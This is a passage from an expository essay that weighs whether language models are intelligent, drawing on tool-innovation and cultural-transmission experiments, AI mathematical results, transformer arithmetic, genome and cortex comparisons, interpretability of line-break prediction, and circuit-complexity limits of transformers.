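| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest OpenAI model tested, text-davinci-003, scored far below chance on innovation, as we would expect if it kept choosing the associated object. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of language may not be enough to discover new uses for tools. But GPT-4 was only nine points behind the children, who were more than ten points behind the adults, and nobody took the children's scores as evidence that they can't innovate.

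Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) made this comparison with a harder version of the test in *Reasoning about Affordances*. They wrote 20 new problems, so that models couldn't have seen the answers, and included two misleading objects in each. For example, a person or model might have to choose between a screwdriver, a saw, a saucepan and an irrelevant object to hammer in a nail. A hundred British adults chose the right object about 86 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was 12 to 14 percentage points behind when it had to name an object immediately, but scored 85 per cent when it could first assess each option in writing.

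The models' written assessments show how GPT-4o improved on GPT-3.5. When the task was to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 usually rejected a swimming cap, in one case because such caps keep water out. GPT-4o answered that a waterproof cap will also hold water when turned upside down. Both models did very badly at cutting a cucumber into cubes because they rejected a ruler as not sharp enough, while 80 per cent of people saw that it would work. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this is hard to know without having handled rulers and soft vegetables. In a second experiment, with nine objects to choose from, people again did better than GPT-4o, scoring 79 per cent to its 71.

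Even in a new problem, a model may recall facts about a familiar object from its name. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides the name. A player sees eight possible uses, such as piercing something or conducting heat, and tries to find out which one a hidden object has by asking up to 20 yes-or-no questions about its material, shape, size and surface. Five people playing a sample of the games got 64 per cent right on average. The best of 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 46 per cent, and GPT-5 got 36 per cent. The models gained useful information from their first few questions but almost none after about the fifth.

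When the researchers gave models the object's name and asked for its use directly, scores rose to between 55 and 76 per cent. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely on remembering what objects are for. However, naming the object also removes the need to ask good questions, and there is no human score for this version of the task. The test didn't include the strongest models of 2026, so we don't know whether the gap remains.

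Gopnik's group also studied how children discover causes. In *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of their paper, Yiu and colleagues describe a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up when someone puts the right block or combination of blocks on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. Language models that read descriptions of what the children had done and seen struggled to find the rule. The children may have had an advantage because they chose their own experiments and could test whatever they were unsure about. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 also let a model choose its own actions, and the best model's success in them suggests that the 2023 conclusion no longer holds for puzzles of this size.

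### A player that never saw a human game

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves in games between strong human players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero, a more general program, learned chess in the same way. After nine hours and 44 million games against itself, it played a thousand games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, winning 155 and losing six.

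AlphaZero shows that a machine can reach superhuman ability at chess without human examples. People wrote its learning method and gave it the rules, but not the openings or principles that chess players had developed over centuries. Some of what it found was new to those players. DeepMind researchers later extracted ideas from its play, and four grandmasters who studied examples of these ideas became better at finding the right moves.

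Chess suits learning by trial and error because its rules define winning exactly and a computer can play millions of games quickly. A doctor who tried treatments at random to learn which ones worked would kill patients. Reinforcement learning lets language models learn in a similar way to chess programs in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. In medicine, law or history, a model depends much more on what people have written. We should therefore expect language models to make their first real discoveries in subjects where results are easy to check.

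### Proofs, an enzyme and two rejected results

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, many still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which was useful, but it hadn't solved the problems itself.

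Better evidence came within months. In January 2026, people working with GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, a proof-writing system, obtained a proof for Erdős problem 728 and checked it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less on its own. Nobody had found the result in earlier publications, although other mathematicians had proved similar results by similar methods, as is also true of many human proofs.

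On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). Many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI says that results without them could contain errors. A Lean proof makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result in the manuscript. Judging which results matter will take much longer. If even a few dozen are correct, new and interesting, it will be hard to argue that language models only pass on what people already know.

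Discoveries outside mathematics are harder to assess. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026) that Anthropic credited Claude with part of a discovery in biology. The New York Times then reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026) that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, someone would have to compare what the group gave Claude with Claude's output to find out how much it had borrowed, because searching the published literature wouldn't show this.

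Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), ran a small independent test that avoids this difficulty. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't show how often agents fail at research, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the contrast with mathematics is what we would expect if models do best where a program can check whether they have succeeded. In open-ended research, someone has to judge whether an experiment answers the question and whether the answer is worth having.

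### Passing knowledge to the next generation

Human culture needed people to pass on and improve discoveries as well as make them. Researchers have begun to test whether artificial agents can do the same.

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained small reinforcement learning agents, not language models. In one task, an agent had to discover the right order to visit goals on a grid while seeing only the nearby squares. Each new generation could watch the best agent of the previous one, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. The agents were rewarded only for their own success, not for copying. Over several generations, they did better than agents that learned for a single lifetime with the same total experience.

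In one version of the experiment, Cook and colleagues first trained the agents alongside a deliberately imperfect teacher that could see the whole situation. When the task was to learn a sequence of digits, agents whose teacher was too accurate relied on copying and later improved less on what they inherited. Agents whose teacher was too random never learned to benefit from others. This resembles the finding that copying helps a human population only if it also leads to better knowledge. But culture may not explain all of the gain, because each new generation also starts training afresh. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck in what it learned early, and resetting part of a single agent's network also helped.

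Language models most naturally pass on knowledge by writing it down. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one of them, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Liu compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a series of eight agents that played one life each and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next.

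All six models learned less in a chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, a chain had got about as far as a single agent did in four lives. Most of the loss came from summarising summaries, not from the length of the notes. When Liu gave one of the weaker models a 300-character note that stated the rules, it reached the goal 96 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent without a note. But a rule that becomes visible only after several lives is easily lost if each writer has seen just one life and the previous note. In the worlds where chains lost most, the stronger models recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss when each writer could read the full record of earlier lives, though the next agent still received only 300 characters.

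People seem to do better at this. Liu based the design on a 2021 experiment in which people played unfamiliar video games and left messages for the next player. Those chains of players learned about as fast as individuals who could keep playing. The people had two lives each and played different games, so this isn't a direct comparison. When *Language and Experience* (2025) simulated a similar experiment over ten generations, performance improved in all eight games the first generation hadn't already mastered, but in two of them later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. People also keep records, so a scientist can go back to the original measurements when a textbook turns out to be wrong. Developers could give agents the same advantage by saving everything that happens.

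A culture also has to filter out mistakes. In *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025), four small language models solved problems, mostly in mathematics, and checked one another's solutions. A solution entered a shared collection only if every other model approved it, and all the models then trained on the collection. Each model's average score on four tests rose by 9 to 19 points, and the mean across the models rose from 41.5 to 54.8. When the models trained on one another's unchecked solutions, the mean fell to 37.8.

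These gains brought small models closer to much larger ones but took no model beyond what people or existing AI could do. *GlossoGen* (2026) comes closer to human cumulative culture. Groups of agents invented new languages and taught some of them to new agents, including agents that couldn't have constructed such languages alone. *GlossoGen* concludes that current language models have the necessary ingredients for cumulative culture. That may be right, but unlike the deaf children in Managua, its agents run on models that had already learned from a vast amount of human language. Researchers have not yet shown that language models could create a culture without first learning from ours, or that a society of them would keep improving for hundreds of generations.

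### A person, a library or a society

The library comparison is useful for thinking about where a model's knowledge comes from. It draws attention to the people who wrote the training text, to whether anyone should pay them, and to subjects on which little has been written. It is much less useful for predicting whether a model can solve a new problem, because a library can't solve problems. A model that proves a new theorem is doing something we otherwise see only in people who have learned from what others wrote.

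A model also knows about more subjects than any one person, but it lacks a society's mix of people with different experiences who disagree and correct one another. A thousand copies of the same model have the same weights, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. Zhuang found that a mixed group of models improved faster than groups of similar-sized models. A system in which different models check one another's work, keep full records and answer to human experts can reasonably be compared with a laboratory or a company.

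A single model working on a problem is most like a person who has read far more than anyone could in a lifetime but has trouble learning from new experience. The comparison is imperfect because a person's strengths are much better evidence of what else she can do than a model's are. Still, it suggests a sensible way to test whether a model understands a subject. An examiner testing a well-read candidate would set her a problem that isn't in the books, then ask her to find a problem worth solving, and the same can be done with a model.

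## Whether a simple design and a known training goal count against a model

Some people see no need to test a language model because they think they already know what it is. A transformer has a short, simple design, its builders know every step of it, and they train it to predict the next token. People conclude either that something so simple can't produce intelligence, or that the design and training already explain whatever the model does, so there is no reason to credit it with intelligence as well. A sufficiently capable model would refute the first conclusion, but people could hold the second whatever the model scored on tests.

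### One layer, 96 times

The recipe really is short. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a convenient example because OpenAI published its dimensions. For each position i in the text, the model keeps a list x<sub>i</sub> of 12,288 numbers. The attention part of a layer updates the list like this:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{96} O_h \sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, V_h x_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad a^{h}_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,(Q_h x_i)\cdot(K_h x_j)/\sqrt{128}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\,(Q_h x_i)\cdot(K_h x_k)/\sqrt{128}}}$$

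Each layer has 96 attention heads, which all perform the same operation but have different weights, arranged in grids called Q, K, V and O. A head multiplies the list at position i by Q and the list at position j by K, then measures how well the results match. The better the match, the larger the share a<sub>ij</sub> that position j contributes, and the shares add up to one. V and O determine what information moves from position j to position i. In the sentence about the hungry dog, "dog" would get a large share at the position of "it".

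The other part of the layer works on each position separately:

$$x_i'' = x_i' + B\, g(A x_i')$$

The grid A turns the 12,288 numbers into 49,152. The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. B then turns the result back into 12,288 numbers. These steps make up a whole layer, apart from some small constants and some rescaling.

Across all the heads, Q, K, V and O contain 12,288² weights each, and A and B contain four times as many each. One layer therefore has 12 × 12,288² weights, or about 1.8 billion, and 96 layers have

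$$12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 174 \text{ billion.}$$

The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, with 12,288 numbers for each token, adds another 0.6 billion. That brings the total to the 175 billion that OpenAI reported.

The training goal can be described even more briefly. For each token in the training text, the error is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The error is 0.69 if p was one half and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has published a working program of about 600 lines that builds and trains a model of this kind.

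### The recipe and the trained model

Those 600 lines describe the architecture and the training procedure, but not the trained model. They take up roughly 30 kilobytes, whereas GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each. With random weights, the same architecture produces gibberish. A trained model's abilities depend on its weights, which depend on the text it was trained on.

Kolmogorov complexity, which Legg and Hutter apply to environments, makes this more exact. It is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A random string of the same length has high complexity because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the string itself. Someone with GPT-3's code, its training text and its random starting weights could in principle recompute the trained weights,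 so the complexity of the trained weights can't be much greater than that of all three together. Most of that complexity could come from the text, so the shortness of the code doesn't show that the trained model is simple.

In *From Dennett to Transformers*, which has not been peer reviewed, Abela (2025) suggests that human intelligence may have exceptionally high Kolmogorov complexity. He thinks larger models may get closer to it, but a sceptic could use the same idea to argue that a short recipe never will. His evidence is mainly the brain's high energy use and its number of neurons and synapses. But an object with many parts can still have a short description, as the million repetitions of "01" do. Nobody knows how short a program for human-level intelligence could be.

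Natural selection takes only a sentence to describe, yet it produced the human brain. A short description is therefore no reason to doubt that training on text can produce intelligence, though a sceptic may doubt it for other reasons.

### A genome of less than a gigabyte

If the transformer's code is like a recipe, the brain's closest equivalent is the genome. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the size of the genome with the amount of wiring it has to produce. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes.

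Specifying every connection in a human brain would take far more information than the genome holds. With 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, it takes log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup>, or about 37 bits, to identify the neuron at the other end of a synapse. For 10<sup>14</sup> synapses that comes to 3.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes. Even if the genome described nothing except wiring, it would be some 600,000 times too small. The worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has only about 7,000 synapses, and a list of them would fit easily into its genome.

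The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections, and even a very short rule can connect any number of neurons. Zador's simplest example is a rule that connects each neuron to its four nearest neighbours, although he says such a brain would probably not be very interesting. Growth and experience determine the rest. A recipe much shorter than the finished brain is evidently enough to produce human intelligence, so it can't be a general objection to language models that their recipe is much shorter than the trained model.

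A sceptic can reply that the genome, at 750 megabytes, is still 25,000 times as long as Karpathy's program. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even one per cent of it would be 250 times as long as the program. The genome also contains some detailed knowledge. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and Zador reports that mice raised by foster mothers of another species still build the burrows of their biological parents. He thinks most animal behaviour is innate in this sense. Neither recipe is complete, since the program relies on a large software library and a computer chip, and the genome relies on a living cell. But the comparison doesn't show that a recipe as short as a transformer's is enough.

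The genome's small size could even help animals cope with new situations. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* develops Zador's idea by treating the genome as a compressed version of the brain's wiring that leaves out detail. On this account, because the genome can hold so little, evolution has to find simple circuits that an animal can reuse and adapt when its surroundings change.

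In Zador's view, what people call general intelligence is a specialised set of human abilities, so only a machine built on similar principles to the brain could match it. He accepts that a plane beats a bird in speed, range and cargo, but points out that it can't dive into the water to catch a fish. He wrote in 2019 that artificial networks couldn't approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models, whose design looks little like a brain, have since overtaken four-year-olds in language and in most tests of reasoning. His prediction may be more accurate for skills such as building a nest or stalking prey.

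### Does the cortex repeat one circuit?

A transformer also looks simple because every layer has the same form. Parts of the brain may be built in a similar way. Numenta's theory that the neocortex consists of many copies of one circuit goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, he found that cells stacked vertically in the cortex respond to the same stimulus, such as a light touch on one patch of skin. He called such a group a column and later proposed that columns repeat across the whole cortex. On this view, all areas have much the same circuit, and an area handles vision or hearing because of the signals it receives.

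The best evidence for this comes from an experiment, reported in 2000, in which neuroscientists redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. Zador also notes that the visual and auditory cortex have quite similar wiring.

But the columns have been hard to define. *The life of the cortical column* recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for them in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. They expected pillars but found irregular, curving slabs, and they couldn't always tell whether the columns had distinct boundaries or the cells' responses changed gradually. *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* considers whether neuroscientists should give up the concept. Stained sections of cortex show no clear boundaries between columns.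 Mountcastle suggested that narrower "minicolumns" were separate because their cells connect mainly with one another, but in one example 90 per cent of synapses were with neurons more than a tenth of a millimetre away. *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids* quotes Dale Purves and colleagues, who think columns may have no function and may just be a side effect of how synapses form.

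The layers of the cortex vary too. Barbas, Zikopoulos and John (2022), in *The inevitable inequality of cortical columns*, describe a gradual change in primates from the main visual area, which has six very distinct layers, to the tip of the temporal lobe, where parts of the cortex have no fourth layer. *Towards a “canonical” agranular cortical microcircuit* says that the six-layer scheme breaks down in many areas. But the variation is orderly, and a short set of rules could produce it. Barbas and colleagues found that, throughout the cortex, areas with similar layers tend to have the strongest connections with each other.

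So the cortex probably falls somewhere between one circuit copied everywhere and a collection of unrelated designs. The rest of the brain is more varied, since the cerebellum and the hippocampus have their own circuits. If intelligence depends on that variety, a stack of identical layers would be at a disadvantage, but a transformer's layers are identical only before training. Training gives them different weights, and they end up doing different work.

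### Other designs at the same scale

Researchers have also tried replacing attention, the transformer's most distinctive part, which lets it draw directly on every earlier token. Mamba, a rival design, carries forward a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compared models with 8 billion parameters, each trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. A hybrid of Mamba and some attention was more accurate than the transformer on all 12 standard language tasks, though earlier in training it had been behind on MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects. *How Effective are State Space Models for Machine Translation?* (2024) found that Mamba was competitive with transformers at translation, ran faster and used less memory. Hybrids did better than the other models when the test passages differed in length from the training passages.

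If quite different designs reach a similar level after training on the same text, the text and the amount of training probably explain more of the result than the details of the design do. This is one more reason not to judge a trained model by its design. But these designs all stack layers, adjust their weights with the same kind of algorithm and learn to predict the next token, so they could also share a limit that comes from learning in this way. Both comparisons are from 2024 and used models much smaller than today's best.

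### What "next-token predictor" describes

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that the common phrase "just a next-token predictor" describes what training optimised a language model for, not how the model works. Evolution optimised humans to survive and reproduce, but someone solving an equation isn't thinking about reproduction. A monk can even choose celibacy with a brain that evolved because it helped his ancestors have children.

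Alexander adds that people are predictors too. According to predictive coding, a theory of the brain, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and changes its synapses to make better predictions. The best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know about tigers, so the brain builds a model of the world. A child may learn to add partly because addition predicts what her teacher will say after "three plus three is". In Alexander's view, predicting tokens has a similar effect on a language model, because knowing about the world is the best way to predict what people write about it.

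He calls the parallel very close but not exact, though there are several reasons to think it is looser. Neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain reacts when expectations fail, but they disagree about whether prediction is its main way of learning. In the best-known version of predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher visual areas predict the activity of lower ones, and the lower areas send back the errors. Much of this prediction concerns what the eyes are receiving now, not what comes next. People also learn from pleasure and pain, and they act to change what they will see next, whereas a model in pre-training can't affect which token comes next in the passage.

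Alexander's main point doesn't depend on the parallel, because evolution already shows that a process can produce thoughts that have nothing to do with its goal. "Next-token prediction" has also become a less accurate description of training. When developers reward a model for working code or correct proofs, its probabilities are no longer just estimates of what a human writer would put next. The model still produces one token at a time, but that describes its output, not how it works out what to write.

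However, Alexander goes too far when he says that the processes in both people and models look like "good, normal thinking". Training on prediction could also produce a crude shortcut, such as forming a question by moving the first "is". To find out which kind of process a model has learned, researchers have to test it carefully or examine its internals.

### How a model finds the end of a line

Alexander's example of such an examination is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed maximum width. Old emails, court rulings and computer code often have this format. If lines can have at most 40 characters, the first line of the Gettysburg Address ends after "Four score and seven years ago our", which has 34 characters. Adding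 a space and "fathers" would bring it to 42.

A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a number for each token, which doesn't indicate how many characters the token has. To predict a line break, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the maximum line width and the length of the next word. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually got the breaks right by the third line, at every width the researchers tried from 15 to 150 characters.

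The counting starts in the first layer, where several attention heads estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. They roughly multiply the number of tokens by four, the average number of characters in a token, and then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Each head covers a different stretch of the line, and heads in the second layer make the total more accurate.

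The model stores the count along a curve that twists through six dimensions, a little like the thread of a screw. Training produced this as a compromise between two alternatives. A single number that grew along the line would make it hard to tell 41 from 42 on a scale that runs to 150, while a separate dimension for each count would take up 150 dimensions. Ten features, or patterns of activity that the researchers extracted from the model, each correspond to a stretch of the curve. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place.

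At each line break, the model also stores the length of the line that just ended. Other attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, compare this width with the current count. They rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and a good match means the line is nearly full. One of these heads would give similar signals with five characters left and with 17, so the model combines several heads that respond most strongly at different distances from the end.

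The last step is to check whether the next word fits. The model stores the space left and the length of the likely next word in dimensions at right angles to each other, which makes them easy to compare. In one example with a limit of 50 characters per line, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which needed ten more with its space and full stop. The model gave a line break a probability of 0.79.

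Gurnee and colleagues then checked that the model uses the curve. When they erased the six dimensions, its predictions got much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the pattern for 42 characters with the pattern for a different count could change whether the model predicted a break.

The researchers also created something like an optical illusion. In records of changes to computer code, @@ can mark where a line count should restart. When they inserted @@ into the sentence about aluminium without changing the length of the line, some counting heads used @@ as well as the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and most of the few that were very disruptive also occur in code.

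The study covers one narrow task, which the researchers recommend partly because models do it well. It does not explain some steps, such as how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same mechanism in models that anyone can download. Most had a similar count, though usually in later layers, and T-Tech did not test whether the models use it. GPT-2 XL predicted 20 per cent of the line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410m, about a quarter of its size, predicted 64 per cent. T-Tech suspects that Pythia's training text contained more examples of this format.

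Placing line breaks doesn't take much intelligence, but it is literally next-token prediction. No one could have worked out from the layer formulas and the training goal alone that the model would store a count along a curve in six dimensions. Training on prediction produced a procedure for tracking quantities that the text never states. Other abilities may rest on better or worse procedures, and researchers have traced only a few in this much detail.

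### Vannacci's sufficient explanation

In a letter to *Nature* replying to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci argues that we can explain a language model's behaviour without attributing understanding or intelligence to it. We have no full account of how the human mind works, so when people behave intelligently, we have no alternative to intelligence as the explanation. For a language model we do have an alternative, which he describes as the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He accepts that the details are hard to trace, but he thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain the model's behaviour. In his view, to establish that a machine had general intelligence, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

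The argument assumes that explaining behaviour by a mechanism rules out explaining it by intelligence. Suppose neuroscientists could explain how every neuron responds to its inputs and how every synapse changes, and could account for each word a mathematician writes in terms of her neurons. On Vannacci's reasoning, this mechanism would sufficiently explain her behaviour, so we would have no reason to call her intelligent. That can't be right, because discovering how her intelligence works wouldn't show that she lacks it.

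Vannacci could reply that people count as intelligent whatever neuroscience discovers, because our concept of intelligence comes from them. But then the relevant difference between the mathematician and the model would be that one is human, and it would no longer matter whether anyone knows the mechanism. No fully understood machine could meet his condition for general intelligence either, because its mechanism would account for everything it does. Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence isn't impossible in principle, but by his test it could appear only in a machine that its builders didn't fully understand.

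Even for today's models, the mechanism he names explains less than he claims. GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410m are both transformers that learned to predict tokens, so that can't explain why one of them places line breaks three times as well as the other. It also can't explain why a model from 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems while GPT-2 couldn't reliably do ordinary arithmetic. Similarly, natural selection explains why bats can catch moths in the dark, but biologists had to study bats to learn that they do it by echolocation.

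Knowing the mechanism sometimes shows that there was less intelligence than we thought. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered that Hans was watching for tiny movements people made unknowingly when he reached the right number. This explanation predicted that Hans would fail when the person asking didn't know the answer. He did, which undermined the claim that he could do arithmetic. To make a similar case against a language model, a sceptic would have to name a mechanism that predicts particular failures and show that they happen. Pointing out that the model predicts tokens isn't enough, because that doesn't imply any particular failure. One mechanism that does is answering from memory, which accounts for GPT-4's poor results on new programming problems.

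### Capability and economy

In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell object less to the simplicity of the design than to the complexity of the trained model.

Researchers often say that abilities "emerge" in language models, meaning they appear suddenly as models get larger. In one well-known case, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Part of such a jump can come from the scoring, and critics have found that some jumps become gradual under a different measure. For example, if an answer has three digits and each is right independently of the others, raising the accuracy for each digit from 43 to 93 per cent raises the share of fully correct answers from 8 to 80 per cent.

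Krakauer and colleagues define emergence as physicists do, rather than as a sudden jump. In physics, a property emerges when a system allows a new and much shorter description that ignores most of the detail. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and density without following individual molecules. A language model would show something similar if it developed a compact internal description of its subject and used it to solve problems. In September 2025, Krakauer and colleagues thought the evidence for this was suggestive but incomplete. The line-break study, published the following month, fits their criteria well, since six dimensions represent 150 different counts and changing the pattern in those dimensions changes what the model predicts.

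Krakauer and colleagues would call this an emergent capability, but they don't think capabilities add up to intelligence. A pocket calculator has many efficient methods for arithmetic, but it can't notice that two of them are alike or adapt one to a new purpose. Good mathematicians are often poor at arithmetic but good at analogies. Physicists found that one idea, the inverse square law, applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues see intelligence as the ability to do more with less, which means solving many problems quickly and with little effort by adapting a few ideas. They suspect that language models do more with more, and they quote Anthropic researchers on the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers.

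They also describe an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of associations between symbols, one for each context. Monkeys needed long training by trial and error before their brain activity reflected the two contexts. In people, this could happen within minutes after someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown this kind of reorganisation in a language model. Models routinely show similar behaviour, because a user can state a new rule in one sentence and the model will apply it. But finding out what happens inside the model when it does so would take studies like the one on line breaks.

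This is a better objection than the argument from simplicity because researchers can test it. However, it applies only if the definition of intelligence includes economy, as Chollet's does, rather than performance alone. The comparison also isn't quite fair to the model. A physicist can write the inverse square law compactly, but she understands it with a brain of some 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, and a full description of their activity would be as unwieldy as anything Anthropic has found. A model's proof can also be short and use only a few ideas, even if producing it involved billions of weights. The fairest way to look for economy is therefore to compare people's reasoning with models' reasoning, for instance by giving both a method from one field and a problem in another that they can solve only by adapting the method.

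## What has been proved about what transformers can compute

A sceptic can accept that a short recipe may produce a complicated model and still suspect that a stack of transformer layers is the wrong kind of machine for thinking. Computer scientists have turned this suspicion into a question they can answer with proofs, by studying the architecture's expressive power, which is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. No training can produce a transformer that always gets a task right if the task lies outside that set. Training may still fail to find the right weights for a task inside it.

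### Work that grows with the input

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the work needed to solve them grows as the input gets longer. The class P contains the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Sorting is in P because even a crude method needs only about n² comparisons to put n names in order.

The class TC<sup>0</sup> allows far less time but lets many simple processors work at once, in rounds. A problem is in TC<sup>0</sup> if they can always solve it in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. In the formal definition, the processors are gates in a circuit. Their number may grow as a fixed power of the input length n, and each gate can check whether at least k of its inputs are 1. A single gate can therefore tell whether a majority of n people voted yes. Multiplying two numbers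 takes several rounds, but the same fixed limit holds even if the numbers have a million digits.

NC<sup>1</sup> lies between these two. Its gates have at most two inputs each, and the number of rounds may grow with the logarithm of n, so doubling n adds only a constant number of rounds.

$$\mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{P}$$

Each class contains the one to its left, but nobody has proved that any of them is larger than its neighbour.

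### A transformer that answers at once

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> if it answers without writing any intermediate text. They assume that the number of layers is fixed and that the precision of the numbers inside the model grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A number with that precision can point to any position in the text, which takes 20 bits for a text of a million tokens.

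The proof considers the computation in one layer, where the model multiplies numbers at every position, adds up contributions from as many as n other positions and divides to get the attention shares. Threshold circuits can do each of these operations in a fixed number of rounds, for all positions at the same time. A model with 96 layers repeats this 96 times however long the text is, so the total number of rounds is also fixed.

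The same property makes transformers quick to train, because the hardware can process every token of a passage at once. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) supports this by proving that Mamba, a rival design that carries a summary from token to token, also stays within TC<sup>0</sup>.

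Real models are weaker than the proof assumes in one respect, because they store each number in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, note that a common 16-bit format can't represent 257, so a model using it can't take an exactly even average over 257 tokens. They proved that with a fixed number of bits, and rounding after every addition, a transformer can't always tell whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$*, showed that transformers remain within TC<sup>0</sup> even with far more precision than is practical.

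### Five people changing rooms

Five people have one room each, and pairs of them swap rooms. A model reads the list of swaps and has to output each person's final room.

| Swap | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 | Room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve |
| Ann and Cara | Cara | Ben | Ann | Dev | Eve |
| Cara and Eve | Eve | Ben | Ann | Dev | Cara |
| Ben and Dev | Eve | Dev | Ann | Ben | Cara |

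The order of the swaps matters. If Cara and Eve had swapped before Ann and Cara did, Ann would be in room 5 instead of room 3. But a light switch's final position depends only on how many times it is flipped, which threshold gates can count easily.

The obvious method takes one step per swap, but helpers working in parallel need fewer steps. One helper can combine the first two swaps without knowing who is in which room: Ann gets the room Cara had, Cara gets Eve's, and Eve gets Ann's. At the same time, other helpers combine the third and fourth swaps, the fifth and sixth, and so on. A thousand swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and after ten rounds only one is left. A million swaps take 20 rounds. This method shows that the problem is in NC<sup>1</sup>, but it doesn't show that the problem is in TC<sup>0</sup>, because the number of rounds grows with the length of the list.

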